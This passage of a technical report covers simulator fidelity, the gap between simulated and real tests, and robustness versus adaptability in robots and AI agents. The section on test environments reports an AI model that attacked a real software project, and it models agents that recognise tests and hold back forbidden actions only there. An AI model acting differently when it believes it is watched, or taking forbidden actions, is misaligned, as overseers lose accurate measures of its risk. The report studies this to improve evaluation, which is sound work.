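The mission in a 10-knot wind shows why this is easy to miss. A controller corrects any deviation from the target speed and heading, so it also corrects for errors in the flight model. A car's cruise control does the same on a hill. If a simulated hill is too gentle, the simulated car holds the same speed as the real one, and only their throttle settings differ. Their speeds differ once the real throttle is fully open.

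For the helicopter, the hidden difference can determine whether a flight passes. This time the required reserve was 20 per cent, so an actuator held at 0.70 would pass with a score of 0.67. If the other model needed 0.85 to fly the same path, the score would be 1.17 and the flight would fail. An engineer who compared only the flight paths would have missed this difference and approved the linear models.

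Page and colleagues say in their discussion that the linear models needed more control input, but in their conclusions that the non-linear model did. They also list east among the directions where the linear models gave the larger envelope, and again among those where the non-linear model did. One "east" may be a slip for "west", since elsewhere they place the main differences in the south and west.

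The linear models gave a larger envelope than the non-linear model in the north of the chart and a smaller one in the south. If the non-linear model is closer to the truth, the linear models included unsafe winds in the north and excluded safe ones in the south. Shrinking the whole envelope by a few knots would reduce the error in the north but increase it in the south.

In the south-east and south-west, both kinds of model gave the same limit, but a different part of the drone failed first in each model. The agreement is therefore partly a coincidence and might disappear if the operator changed one of the specifications. It could also mislead an engineer into improving the wrong part.

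Much of the disagreement probably arises because the team chose its linear models by forward speed, wind speed and wind direction, but not by sideways speed. In a crosswind, the guidance system turns and rolls the helicopter into the wind, which gives it considerable sideways speed. The team recommends adding this parameter. The non-linear model is also only an approximation of the real helicopter. It is scaled from a model of a larger aircraft, the Yamaha R-MAX, and engineers had only partly checked that model against flight data.

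### Combining cheap and costly simulators

Page and colleagues suggest making a first estimate with linear models and then refining it with the non-linear model. *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (Gong, Feng and Pan, 2022) presents a method for choosing which simulator to use and which condition to test for each run.

Gong and colleagues' example is a cut-in with two parameters, the gap between the cars and how fast it is changing. The simulator that needs the most computation recalculates the car's speed every 0.2 seconds, while those that need less do so every 0.5 to 5 seconds. The team counted any gap below 3 m as an accident and weighted the results by 414,770 cut-ins recorded on real roads.

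| Time step | Cost of one run | Accidents per 1,000 cut-ins | Cost of a good estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 1 | 1.49 | 82, used alone |
| 0.5 s | 0.4 | 1.38 | 42, combined with 0.2 s |
| 1 s | 0.2 | 1.20 | 38, combined with 0.2 s |
| 2 s | 0.1 | 1.11 | 39, combined with 0.2 s |
| 5 s | 0.04 | 4.73 | Over 60, combined with 0.2 s |

The last column gives the amount of computation at which the middle 70 per cent of repeated estimates were within 10 per cent of the high-fidelity simulator's accident rate. Three of the low-fidelity simulators understated the rate by 8 to 25 per cent. The crudest overstated it by 217 per cent because it produced accidents across a region of conditions where the high-fidelity simulator produced none.

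The method fits one Gaussian process to the low-fidelity simulator's results and another to the difference between the two simulators. For each possible next run, it estimates how much the run would reduce the uncertainty about the accident rate and divides this by the computing time it needs. The low-fidelity runs ended up scattered over the scenario space, while the high-fidelity ones clustered along the edge. Far from the edge, a one-metre error in the gap doesn't change whether a run counts as an accident.

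Low compute use alone did not make a simulator useful. The method did about eight low-compute runs for every high-compute run when the simulator's time step was 2 seconds, but only about four when it was 5 seconds, although the 5-second runs needed less than half as much compute. The method also began with 200 runs of the crudest simulator, many of them misleading, and had to use high-compute runs to correct them.

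The combination can only be as accurate as the high-fidelity simulator. If both simulators assume dry roads, the difference between their results contains no information about wet ones. Gong and colleagues propose combining other pairs of tools in the same way, including simulations and road tests. Runs in a real car could replace those in the high-fidelity simulator, though testers would have to repeat some of them because real outcomes vary by chance.

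### Measuring the gap with reality

A simulation can look realistic and still wrongly predict whether a car will pass a test. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulated and real driving. They warn that reducing one difference, such as by making camera images more lifelike, does not establish that a car will pass and fail the same tests in simulation and in reality. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one of four things: what the sensors detect, how the driving software behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe.

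Testers can locate the source of the gap by replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares four set-ups: software alone, a real vehicle in a virtual world, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and a fully real test. If the result changes when a real vehicle replaces the simulated one, the vehicle model is a likely cause. If it changes only when the car uses real camera images, the simulated images are a more likely cause.

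The most direct check for an operating envelope is to run the same conditions both ways and compare the verdicts. In an invented example with 100 conditions, the results might be:

| | Real run passes | Real run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator predicts a pass | 74 | 6 |
| Simulator predicts a failure | 9 | 11 |

The verdicts agree in 85 per cent of conditions. If the tester added 900 easy conditions where both verdicts are a pass, agreement would rise to 98.5 per cent, but the edge would be no more accurate. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that the edge is accurate unless many of the conditions lie near it. The tester should also report the six cases of false confidence separately.

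A test condition can't be repeated when a failure is unique. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), which deals with automated experiments at large research facilities, proposes measuring the gap from a single event as −ln P, where P is the probability the simulator assigned to what happened. An outcome with a probability of one half scores 0.7, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores 6.9. Under the proposal, the facility is liable for a failure that scores above an agreed limit, because its simulator provided no warning. Below the limit, the user is liable for having ignored the prediction. But events to which a perfect simulator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 will still happen occasionally, so a single high score doesn't prove a modelling error.

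Once testers have measured the error, they can allow for it by requiring a larger predicted margin. Suppose a simulator overstates the margin by 0.04 on average across ten paired runs near the edge, with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the errors are normally distributed, the tester should require a margin of 0.04 + 2.91 × 0.06, or 0.21, to cover 95 per cent of them with 95 per cent confidence. The multiplier is large because ten pairs give only a rough estimate of the spread. With 30 pairs, the multiplier drops to 2.22 and the required margin to 0.17.

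These allowances shrink the envelope by 4.3 and 3.5 knots where the margin falls by 0.05 per knot. Where it falls by only 0.01 per knot, they shrink it by 21 and 17 knots, which may be the whole envelope. The allowances are therefore practical when the margin falls steeply, but when it falls gradually the operator probably needs a better simulator or more real runs.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

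Paired runs can also correct an average. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela and colleagues estimate a robot's real success rate as

average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs. It then attempts 60 further tasks both in simulation and in reality, and succeeds in 53 of the simulated attempts and 48 of the real ones. The correction is −5/60, or −8.3 percentage points, so the estimated real-world success rate is 81.7 per cent.

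Whether the simulator helps depends on how often its outcomes differ from the real ones. The totals of 53 and 48 are consistent with either 7 or 15 disagreements among the 60 pairs. With 7, the standard error of the estimate is 4.3 points, compared with 5.2 points for the 60 real runs alone. With 15, it is 6.4 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern with a real robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items. They ran 60 paired evaluations of a policy trained to pick up a tomato and another 60 of π0, a general-purpose policy.

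| Test | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, various objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | None |

The simulator distinguished the difficult starting position from the easy ones, but when the difficult one was excluded, it could not predict the smaller differences among the rest. The same problem could affect a map of the operating envelope's edge, because a simulator may separate calm air from a gale very well and still be unable to separate 11 knots of wind from 12.

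More simulation could not make up for this. When the team increased the simulated runs to 50,000 in the test with four positions, the uncertainty levelled off at a value set by the differences within the pairs. To make the pairs comparable, they gave the policy the same random seed in the simulated and real runs, and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting points for each real run.

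If a simulator is 10 points too optimistic in dim light and 10 points too pessimistic in bright light, the average correction may be zero even though both halves of the map are wrong. A tester could instead model the gap under each condition, as Gong and colleagues do for two simulators. This requires enough real runs on both sides of every important edge. Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating real trials where the gap is largest, but leave this for future work.

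### Learned video simulators

Building a physical simulation of every kitchen or warehouse takes a lot of work, so researchers are training neural networks to generate the video that a robot's camera would record after each movement. The robot's policy responds to the generated video, and a person or another AI model judges whether the task succeeded.

These simulators can already rank robot policies well. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real results for eight policies, with simulations that took 100 hours of computing time on Nvidia H100 chips. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose simulator learned from a robot playing with objects on its own, reports a correlation of 0.88.

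Predicted failure rates can correlate closely with real ones and still be wrong. A simulator that halves every failure rate would predict 2, 5 and 10 per cent for policies that really fail in 4, 10 and 20 per cent of runs. The correlation would be 1, but a tester with a risk limit of 5 per cent would accept the second policy, which fails twice as often as allowed. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a simulator used to evaluate policies should preserve their success rates and risks as well as their ranking.

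The reported errors mostly overstate how well policies perform. In both *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), policies did better in the generated videos than in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one cause. When a robot fails to grasp an object, a video model may show the object in its gripper anyway and complete the task. In the comparison model's results, the error is largest for the worst policies. On the trend line, a true success rate of 10 per cent corresponds to an estimate of 18 per cent, and a true rate of 90 per cent to an estimate of 91 per cent.

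The improved model in *DreamTrue* reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulation rather than real robots. An error of 7 points is acceptable for choosing between a policy that succeeds in 50 per cent of runs and one that succeeds in 80 per cent, but it is too large to locate the edge of an envelope with a risk limit of 1 or 5 per cent.

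A simulator that matched real results for past policies may also fail to match them for new ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may be inaccurate for one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation. Automatic searches for better policies make this more likely because they select whatever scores well in the simulator, including tricks that would fail on a real table.

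### Checking the model during a mission

A robot can keep checking its model after testing ends. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) gave a wheeled robot access to a simulation of itself and its surroundings. Before the robot sets off, its program simulates the trip ten times to predict where the robot will be at each moment. During the trip, the program compares the robot's actual position with these predictions every second.

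The comparison uses a surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. A value near 1 means that the robot is almost exactly where the model expected. If the model predicts a position 5 m along the route, with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the robot is at 3 m, the robot is two standard deviations from the prediction and the index is 0.046. The program calculates the index for each position coordinate and uses the lowest.

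In trials with a real robot, the index averaged 0.91 when the model included sandbags on the floor, 0.60 when it left them out, and 0.26 when a box unexpectedly blocked the route. If the index drops below a chosen threshold, the program simulates the rest of the trip again and recalculates the confidence that the robot will arrive on time. Checking the index takes 0.003 seconds and the reassessment takes 46 seconds, so the program can't repeat the full simulation every second. A higher threshold triggers more reassessments, which makes the reported confidence more accurate but uses more computing time.

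Conlon and colleagues demonstrated the method on ten trips in which a box blocked the robot's way, using a threshold of 0.05. The program reported "very bad confidence", and a supervisor steered the robot around the box. After another simulation, the program reported "very good confidence" and the robot finished the trip alone. The index shows only that something unexpected has happened. The unexpected event could make the task easier, so the second simulation is needed to find out how it affects the mission.

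The new simulation helps only if the robot can identify what the old one left out. In these trials it could, because the box carried tags that the robot's camera could read. A robot slowed by a slippery patch it cannot see would simulate a dry floor again and might remain just as confident.

The choice of measurements also matters. This robot compared only positions, but a controller can keep a vehicle on course even as its actuators reach the limits of their travel, as in the oil-rig helicopter example. A monitor for that helicopter should compare control inputs as well as positions.

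### When the model is a test environment

For software agents, the test environment serves as the simulator. In τ-bench, the customer-service test, a second language model acts as the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) explains that an agent passes if it leaves the database in the one correct final state and gives the customer all the required information.

Simulated customers are easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative and more alike, gave more information at the start, and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. The study found that these differences can change how often the agent succeeds.

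*UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer who gives a phone number before the agent has asked for it, which removes a step the task was meant to test. Suppose an agent forgets to ask for an essential detail in 10 per cent of conversations. If simulated customers volunteer the detail 80 per cent of the time, the agent fails in only 2 per cent of tests. If real customers volunteer it 30 per cent of the time, the agent fails in 7 per cent of their conversations, which is outside an envelope that allows failure in 5 per cent. This problem may not be visible in the agent's score, since *UserProxyBench* found that the simulated customers' most common mistake hardly affected it.

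The tools in a test can also be imitations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed an incident in which an AI model had attacked a real software project. In the replay, a program invented the replies to the tested models' commands. Newer models from Anthropic attacked less often, but their output also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, which may explain part of the improvement.

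If an agent behaves differently because it recognises a test, that is a modelling error. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 5 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and never takes the action in those. The measured rate will be 0.05 × 0.20, or 1 per cent, however many runs the tester makes. The error can grow as agents improve, even if the test environment stays the same. A test may instead overstate the rate if an agent takes risks because it believes nothing in the test is real.

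Testers can correct for unrealistic customers by pairing some simulated conversations with human ones, as Badithela and colleagues do with robot trials. But an agent may still recognise that a conversation is staged, even when it is with a person, so some of the comparison runs have to come from actual work, with someone checking each consequential action before it takes effect.

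## When does a wide envelope show robustness, and when adaptability?

An operating envelope shows which conditions a system can handle, but not how it came to handle them. A warehouse robot that carries loads of up to 8 kg may have been able to on its first day, or it may have dropped several boxes while learning. Anyone who buys a second robot or erases the first one's memory needs to know which, because a robot that had to learn may drop boxes again.

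A robust system maintains its performance when conditions change, without lasting changes to itself. An adaptable system recovers or extends its performance by changing, for instance through learning. Either kind of system can have the same wide envelope.

### Invariant, responsive and adaptive systems

Jensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a system can keep performing well when its task or surroundings change. An invariant system behaves the same way whatever happens. A responsive system reacts to the change but carries nothing over to its next task, so it will react the same way if the same conditions return. An adaptive system carries information over and can do better next time.

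Suppose wind blows dust across a road. An invariant car keeps its usual speed, which helps it arrive on time but may not be safe. A responsive car slows down whenever it detects dust. An adaptive car learns over several trips how much the dust lengthens its braking distance, and chooses its speed accordingly. One car can combine all three behaviours, for example by ignoring the temperature, slowing down for dust and learning about ice.

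Jensen and colleagues treat invariance, responsiveness and adaptation as three routes to robustness. This report calls invariant and responsive systems robust but adaptive systems adaptable, because an envelope measured before a system has learned may not apply afterwards. Other things being equal, Jensen and colleagues prefer invariant systems, which need no time to adapt, but they expect successful responsive and adaptive systems to cope with a wider range of changes.

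Control engineers define these terms differently. They call a controller adaptive if it adjusts its own settings during a single run, for instance by estimating the weight of a load and pushing harder. A robust controller is designed to work across the whole expected range without changing its settings. Jensen and colleagues would call an adaptive controller responsive if it returns to its original settings before the next run.

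A pass/fail map also leaves out how a system gets through a disturbance. In its review of earlier research, *Resilience for Goal-Based Agents*, by Leaf, Adams and colleagues, separates resistance, which is how little performance drops, from recovery, which is how fast it returns. A system may be good at only one of these. One robot may hardly slow down on ice, while another stumbles badly but regains its pace a second later. If both reach their destination, only a record of their speed will show the difference.

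### The cleared-memory test

A tester can separate robustness from adaptability by mapping the envelope twice. For the first map, the tester clears the system's memory before every run. The system then gains experience from t runs, and the tester saves a copy of it. For the second map, the tester restores that copy before every run. If p_t(θ) is the probability of failure at condition θ after t runs of experience, the two envelopes are

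E₀ = { θ : p₀(θ) ≤ ε }

E_t = { θ : p_t(θ) ≤ ε }

E₀ measures robustness. The conditions in E_t but not in E₀ are those the system has gained by adapting, and the conditions in E₀ but not in E_t are those it has lost. The tester should also report t and the number of failures during those t runs, because they show how many runs and failures the gain took.

Testers need to restore the saved copy because the robot can also learn from test runs. Mapping nine loads, from 0 to 8 kg, at a risk limit of 1 per cent takes at least 299 runs per load, or 2,691 in total. A robot that kept learning throughout would be much more skilled by the end of the mapping than at the start.

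Clearing the memory means removing everything the system has stored since delivery, including notes, saved files and changes to its neural networks, while keeping whatever it learned in the factory. A responsive system should produce the same map twice, however quickly it reacts within a run.

An envelope can also grow for reasons unrelated to memory. For example, a new gearbox may run more smoothly after a few hours. To check, the tester can clear the memory again after the t runs and make a third map. If the gain disappears, it came from memory.

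The result also depends on what the system experienced, since a robot learns little about heavy boxes from ten runs with light ones. If one trained copy succeeds 299 times, that is evidence about that copy only. To support the claim that any new robot will carry 8 kg after ten practice runs, the tester has to train 299 copies separately and test each once. With ten practice runs and one test per copy, that takes 3,289 runs for a single load.

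Both maps have to use the same definition of success, even if the system changes its own requirements. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu and Garlan, 2024) describes an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The vehicle normally has to regain sight of a lost pipeline within 5 seconds. In murky water, its software can relax this limit to 15 seconds, and it tightens the limit again when the water clears. Relaxing the limit is sensible during a mission, but a tester who scored the runs against the relaxed limit would record a wider envelope even though the vehicle had become no better at finding pipelines.

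A system with a mechanism for learning may still show no growth. In Gupta's tests of software agents, the design that reflected on its mistakes did slightly worse under tool faults than the simpler one, though the difference may be due to chance.

### What early failures cost

Two invented controllers for a warehouse robot show why a single map isn't enough:

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
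| Envelope with memory cleared | 0–6 kg | 0–4 kg |
| Envelope after ten runs | 0–6 kg | 0–8 kg |
| Gained by adapting | Nothing | 4–8 kg |

A is more robust and B is more adaptable. An operator who needs to move 5 kg boxes on the first day should buy A, and one who will eventually need to move 7 kg boxes should buy B. For a mixture of boxes, the choice depends on how serious a failure would be.

Suppose that the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 8 kg, and that each controller always succeeds up to its limit and always fails beyond it. B's limit rises in equal steps from 4 kg on the first run to 8 kg on the tenth. B then fails half the time on its first run and never on its tenth, and its expected number of failures is

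9/18 + 8/18 + 7/18 + … + 0/18 = 2.5

A quarter of the boxes are too heavy for A. The operator knows this limit and can have a person carry those boxes, at €5 each, so A costs an average of €1.25 per box. B has to attempt heavy boxes to learn. If a dropped box costs €20, B's early failures cost €50, and B becomes the cheaper choice after 40 boxes. If a dropped box costs €2,000, B becomes cheaper only after 4,000. And if a box could fall on someone's foot, the operator might not accept any failures for the sake of learning.

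The number of robots also matters. If the operator can copy one robot's memory to a hundred others, the whole fleet learns for €50. If each robot has to learn separately, or each software update erases what the robots have learned, the operator pays again each time. B could also practise with sandbags, which are cheap to drop but may not behave like boxes.

*Robustness and Adaptability Analysis of Future Military Air Transportation Fleets* (Wesolkowski, Mazurek and colleagues, 2009) also defines adaptability by cost. A fleet is robust to the scenarios it can complete with its present aircraft, adaptable to those it could complete after a small extra purchase, and at risk in the rest. The decision-maker chooses how much extra spending counts as small.

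One study simulated 100 possible years of missions and 45,495 fleets. About 5,000 fleets could handle more than 90 per cent of the years without any additions. With 1 per cent more spending, over 10,000 could do so, and with 5 per cent more, nearly all could. Small purchases helped this much partly because the simulated years were similar.

Unlike a learning robot, a fleet doesn't change itself, but the same division works for controller B. It is robust to loads of up to 4 kg, adaptable to loads of 4 to 8 kg, and at risk above that. For an operator who cannot accept any dropped boxes, every load above 4 kg is a risk.

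### Watching the map move

Comparing two maps shows how much a system has changed, but not when. In a US Army Research Laboratory technical note, *Use of Modal Analysis and Surrogate Solution Surfaces*, Debroux (2018) proposes making many maps during a simulated mission. Each map is a surface that shows the system's output for every combination of inputs. Steep slopes mark where the system switches between modes of operation, such as when a drone changes from normal flight to evasive action. If the slopes move from one map to the next, Debroux takes this as a sign of learning.

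Debroux illustrated the idea with a mathematical function of two variables, not an autonomous system. The function has a central peak surrounded by ripples, with three raised or lowered areas that stand for modes. Two of these areas shrink over time to imitate learning. A surrogate model reproduced the surface from 1,099 calculations instead of 40,401, which matters if the tester has to repeat the work many times in one mission.

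A moving boundary shows that a system's behaviour has changed, but not whether it has improved. A drone that evades obstacles later than before may have learned to avoid needless detours or become worse at recognising obstacles. To find out which, the tester has to compare failure rates with the risk limit, as in the cleared-memory test.

Some of the movement may also come from the surrogate, which distorted the three areas in Debroux's example. A tester could fit the surrogate twice to the same saved copy of the system, using different runs each time. If the boundary moves as much between these two fits as it does during the mission, there is no good evidence of learning.

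### Switching settings and gaining new ones

Software engineers use "self-adaptation" for something that is closer to robustness. In Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, the example is a network of battery-powered sensors that send their measurements by radio. The network can choose between three power settings:

| Conditions | Setting | Battery life |
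|---|---|---|
| Little interference, 5 packets of data a second | Minimum | 5–8 years |
| Little interference, 20 packets a second | Medium | 3–5 years |
| Strong interference, 15 packets a second | Maximum | 1–3 years |

The software picks the lowest setting that meets the demand. Weyns and Andersson call this self-adaptation, but in Jensen and colleagues' terms the network is responsive, because the designers provided all three settings and the software makes the same choice whenever the same conditions return.

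Self-evolution would show adaptability by extending what the network can do. The network can send at most 30 packets a second, and its owners may later want 40. In the proposed design, people would still set the new target, but the software would search a catalogue for a suitable radio module, check that it fits the existing devices, test it in an isolated environment and then install it. Weyns and Andersson describe the design as partly speculative.

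At present, people also make most changes of this kind. For example, the robot arm that Majumdar and colleagues retrained improved only because the researchers noticed its weaknesses and collected new demonstrations.

Weyns and Andersson use "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system meets its requirements, whether or not anyone has written them down. That makes it closer to an operating envelope than to a maker's declaration. In their main case, the domain after evolution is the old domain plus the extension:

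D_after = D_before ∪ D_new

This formula assumes that the system keeps everything it could do before, although the paper notes that evolution can remove parts of a domain. For instance, a new radio module might use more power and shorten the network's battery life at 5 packets a second. Testing only the extension would miss this loss.

The design also limits early failures. If the system detects conditions outside its domain, it goes to a safe state before trying to extend itself. Controller B could put down any box that seems too heavy and practise with it later, under supervision. That would prevent many of the dropped boxes, provided B can tell when a box is too heavy.

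### A walking robot that responds

Rapid motor adaptation, a method for four-legged robots, shows how much a system can gain by adapting during a run. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks in simulation, one of which controls the legs. During training, this network also received information that a real robot cannot measure directly, such as ground friction and the weight of its load, compressed into eight numbers.

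The second network learned to estimate those eight numbers from the last half-second of the robot's movements and commands. If the robot steps on oil, its legs don't move as commanded, so the estimates change and the first network adjusts the robot's gait. On the real robot, the second network updates the estimates about ten times a second, and neither network learns anything new.

Kumar and colleagues compared the method with several alternatives in simulation:

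| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed controller trained to tolerate varied conditions | 62.4% |
| Rapid motor adaptation without the second network | 52.1% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| The same controller given the true eight numbers | 76.2% |
| Controller that finds the eight numbers by trial and error | 41.7% |

Switching off the second network lowered performance by 21 percentage points, but this drop overstates the value of adapting, because the first network had learned to rely on the second's estimates. Rapid motor adaptation beat the fixed controller, which had learned to work without those estimates, by only 11 points. The fixed controller was also more cautious, covering an average of 1.13 m per trial, compared with 1.34 m for rapid motor adaptation.

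The trial-and-error controller did worst because it adapted too slowly. It needed 40,000 samples, while the simulated conditions changed on average once every 100 steps. By the time it had found good values for one surface, the robot was on another. It might have done better on a floor that stayed the same, so the speed of adaptation needs to be compared with how fast conditions change.

Despite its name, rapid motor adaptation makes a robot robust rather than adaptable. The robot retains what it learns about a surface for no more than half a second, so even after crossing a hundred oily patches, it has to detect the next one afresh. Its two maps in the cleared-memory test should therefore be identical.

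The real robot weighs 12 kg and carried loads of up to 12 kg, twice the heaviest load in its training. The manufacturer's controller started to perform worse at 8 kg. Without the second network, the robot rarely fell with loads above 8 kg, but it didn't move forward. At those loads it was therefore mostly inside the envelope for avoiding falls but outside the one for delivering loads.

These tests consisted of five trials per condition. Even with five successes, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, so the tests show that the robot can carry 12 kg but not that it does so reliably. The success rates in simulation come from thousands of trials, but they are averages over random mixtures of friction, load and motor strength, so they don't show the limit for any one of these parameters.

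### Learning an unfamiliar game

Software agents can carry much more information from one action to the next. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a benchmark that tests how quickly agents learn the rules of unfamiliar games. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses one action per turn, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. It has to work out the goal without instructions. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

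The score depends on how many actions the agent needs at its first encounter with the game. For each completed level it is

(h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the agent's number. An agent that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Extra credit for beating the baseline is limited. Unfinished levels score nothing, and later levels count for more.

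This scoring measures something close to t in the cleared-memory test, because it counts exploratory actions the same as actions that carry out a plan. But it doesn't produce an operating envelope, because it gives an efficiency score, not a probability of failure.

The foundation reports that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game solved it completely. It kept only games that met this standard. In March 2026 the best AI model in its official results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent.

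Models have improved greatly since then, but their scores depend heavily on how much they can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official test software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model still had its recent moves and its own brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. OpenAI changed both settings to keep the reasoning and summarise old messages instead of deleting them.

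ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* made a similar comparison for a later model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent with the adapted setup. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3 per cent for the standard setup.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup with more memory |
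|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Each row compares the same model with different software around it, so the difference in results comes from the software. The comparison resembles a cleared-memory test, except that the standard setup removes only part of the memory. Also erasing the notes and the record of moves would probably widen the gap.

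The results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that a model can partly make up for missing memory by thinking longer before each move. Raising its reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points to its score with the standard setup but less than one point with the adapted one. More effort didn't always help, since with the standard setup the model scored 35.2 per cent with no reasoning effort, twice its score at low effort.

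With the adapted setup and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure, it learned the games faster than people did. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected efficiency to remain a weakness of AI.

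Whether a wide envelope shows robustness or adaptability depends on what counts as one run. Suppose an agent learns as it plays through the levels of a game, and the software erases everything it has learned when the game ends. If a run is one level, the agent is adaptable, because it carries what it has learned into the next run and does better there. If a run is the whole game, nothing carries over to the next run, so the agent is responsive and its success is robustness. The model's neural network stays the same throughout. An operator should define a run by how the agent will work in practice. For an agent that handles customers' requests, a run might be one request, and the operator would check whether anything the agent learns from Monday's customers is still available on Tuesday.

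A high score can also reflect preparation instead of learning. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which reduces or removes its need to adapt during the test. People can also build their own knowledge of the games into the software around the model. With one such program, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another.

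The foundation therefore keeps most of its games private and makes them different from the public ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's co-founder François Chollet accepts general memory settings available to all of a provider's customers, but not software made for the benchmark. This distinction is sensible for an operating envelope too, because an operator can use a general setting for any task.

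The games are simpler than most real work because their rules never change and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. An agent that has discovered a rule can rely on it. A warehouse robot's grip wears out and its boxes change, so some of what it learned last month may now be wrong.

### Maps that expire

The map of a learning system describes the system at one moment. Mapping nine loads takes 2,691 runs, or about 45 hours at one minute per run. If controller B learns something important every ten runs, a robot at work will have changed many times before the tester finishes mapping its saved copy.

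An operator can stop the learning once the map is complete. The map then stays valid for that robot until its hardware or surroundings change in ways the map doesn't cover, but the robot stops improving. As a compromise, the operator can let a separate copy learn, then test it before it replaces the working version. The robot then improves in steps, and each version has its own map.

Learning can also remove part of the envelope. Jensen and colleagues note that some systems that learn after deployment lose earlier knowledge and skills as they acquire new ones, which makes them less robust if the old conditions return. Suppose controller B carries only heavy boxes for several months and starts gripping boxes under 2 kg too hard. Its envelope, originally 0 to 4 kg, is now 2 to 8 kg. B has gained 4 kg at the top of its range and lost 2 kg at the bottom, but a score based on the envelope's size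 would show only a 2 kg improvement.

Such losses are easy to overlook because a system is most likely to forget conditions it hasn't met for a while. A delivery robot that forgets in July how to walk on snow won't fail on it until winter. The tester therefore has to keep retesting old conditions, including those that have become rare.

A short check can show when a full new map is needed, though it cannot replace one. If B's failure rate at 1 kg has risen from 1 to 10 per cent, 29 runs have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. But they also have a 25 per cent chance of doing so if nothing has changed. Waiting for two failures before raising the alarm cuts false alarms to about 3 per cent, but misses about a fifth of real declines of this size.

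Saved copies of earlier controllers can also restore some of the lost range. If B can weigh a box before lifting it, it could use its original controller for boxes under 2 kg and the newer one for the rest, which would give it an envelope of 0 to 8 kg. It would then be switching between known settings, as the sensor network does.

Physical changes are harder to reverse than software changes. In an example from Leaf and colleagues, a vehicle stuck in sand lets air out of its tyres for better grip. It can then cross the sand, but it has to steer differently on hard ground to avoid collisions. Unless it carries a pump to reinflate the tyres, its old map of hard roads no longer applies, even if its original software is restored.
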